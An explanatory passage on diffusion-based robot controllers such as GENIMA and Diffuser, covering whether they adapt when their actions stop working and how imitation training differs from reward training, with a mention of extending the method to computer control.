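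A system can respond to new observations without adapting when its actions start to have different effects. Suppose an engineer rewired the robot so that GENIMA's controller moved the arm away from the balls. The generator would draw new targets using camera images that showed the arm in the wrong place. But it receives only the current images and the instruction, with no record of earlier attempts, so it would keep drawing the balls where the demonstrators' arm would have gone. Diffuser would also keep planning with its learned model of how the robot moved before the change. ToolArtist and the navigator keep a history, so they could in principle detect that an action had stopped working and try another.

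GENIMA gets feedback from the world but was not trained on a reward, which is the reverse of a tuned text-to-image model. It learned to open windows by copying people who opened them, and training never scored its drawings by what the arm did next.

In the speculative essay *Diffusion Agents*, Shridhar suggests extending the method to computer programs by having a generator draw clicks and scrolls for a controller to carry out. Shridhar also lists training on preferences between whole trajectories as an idea to try. A generator trained that way would earn reward for drawings that lead to preferred events, even if the drawings looked no better.
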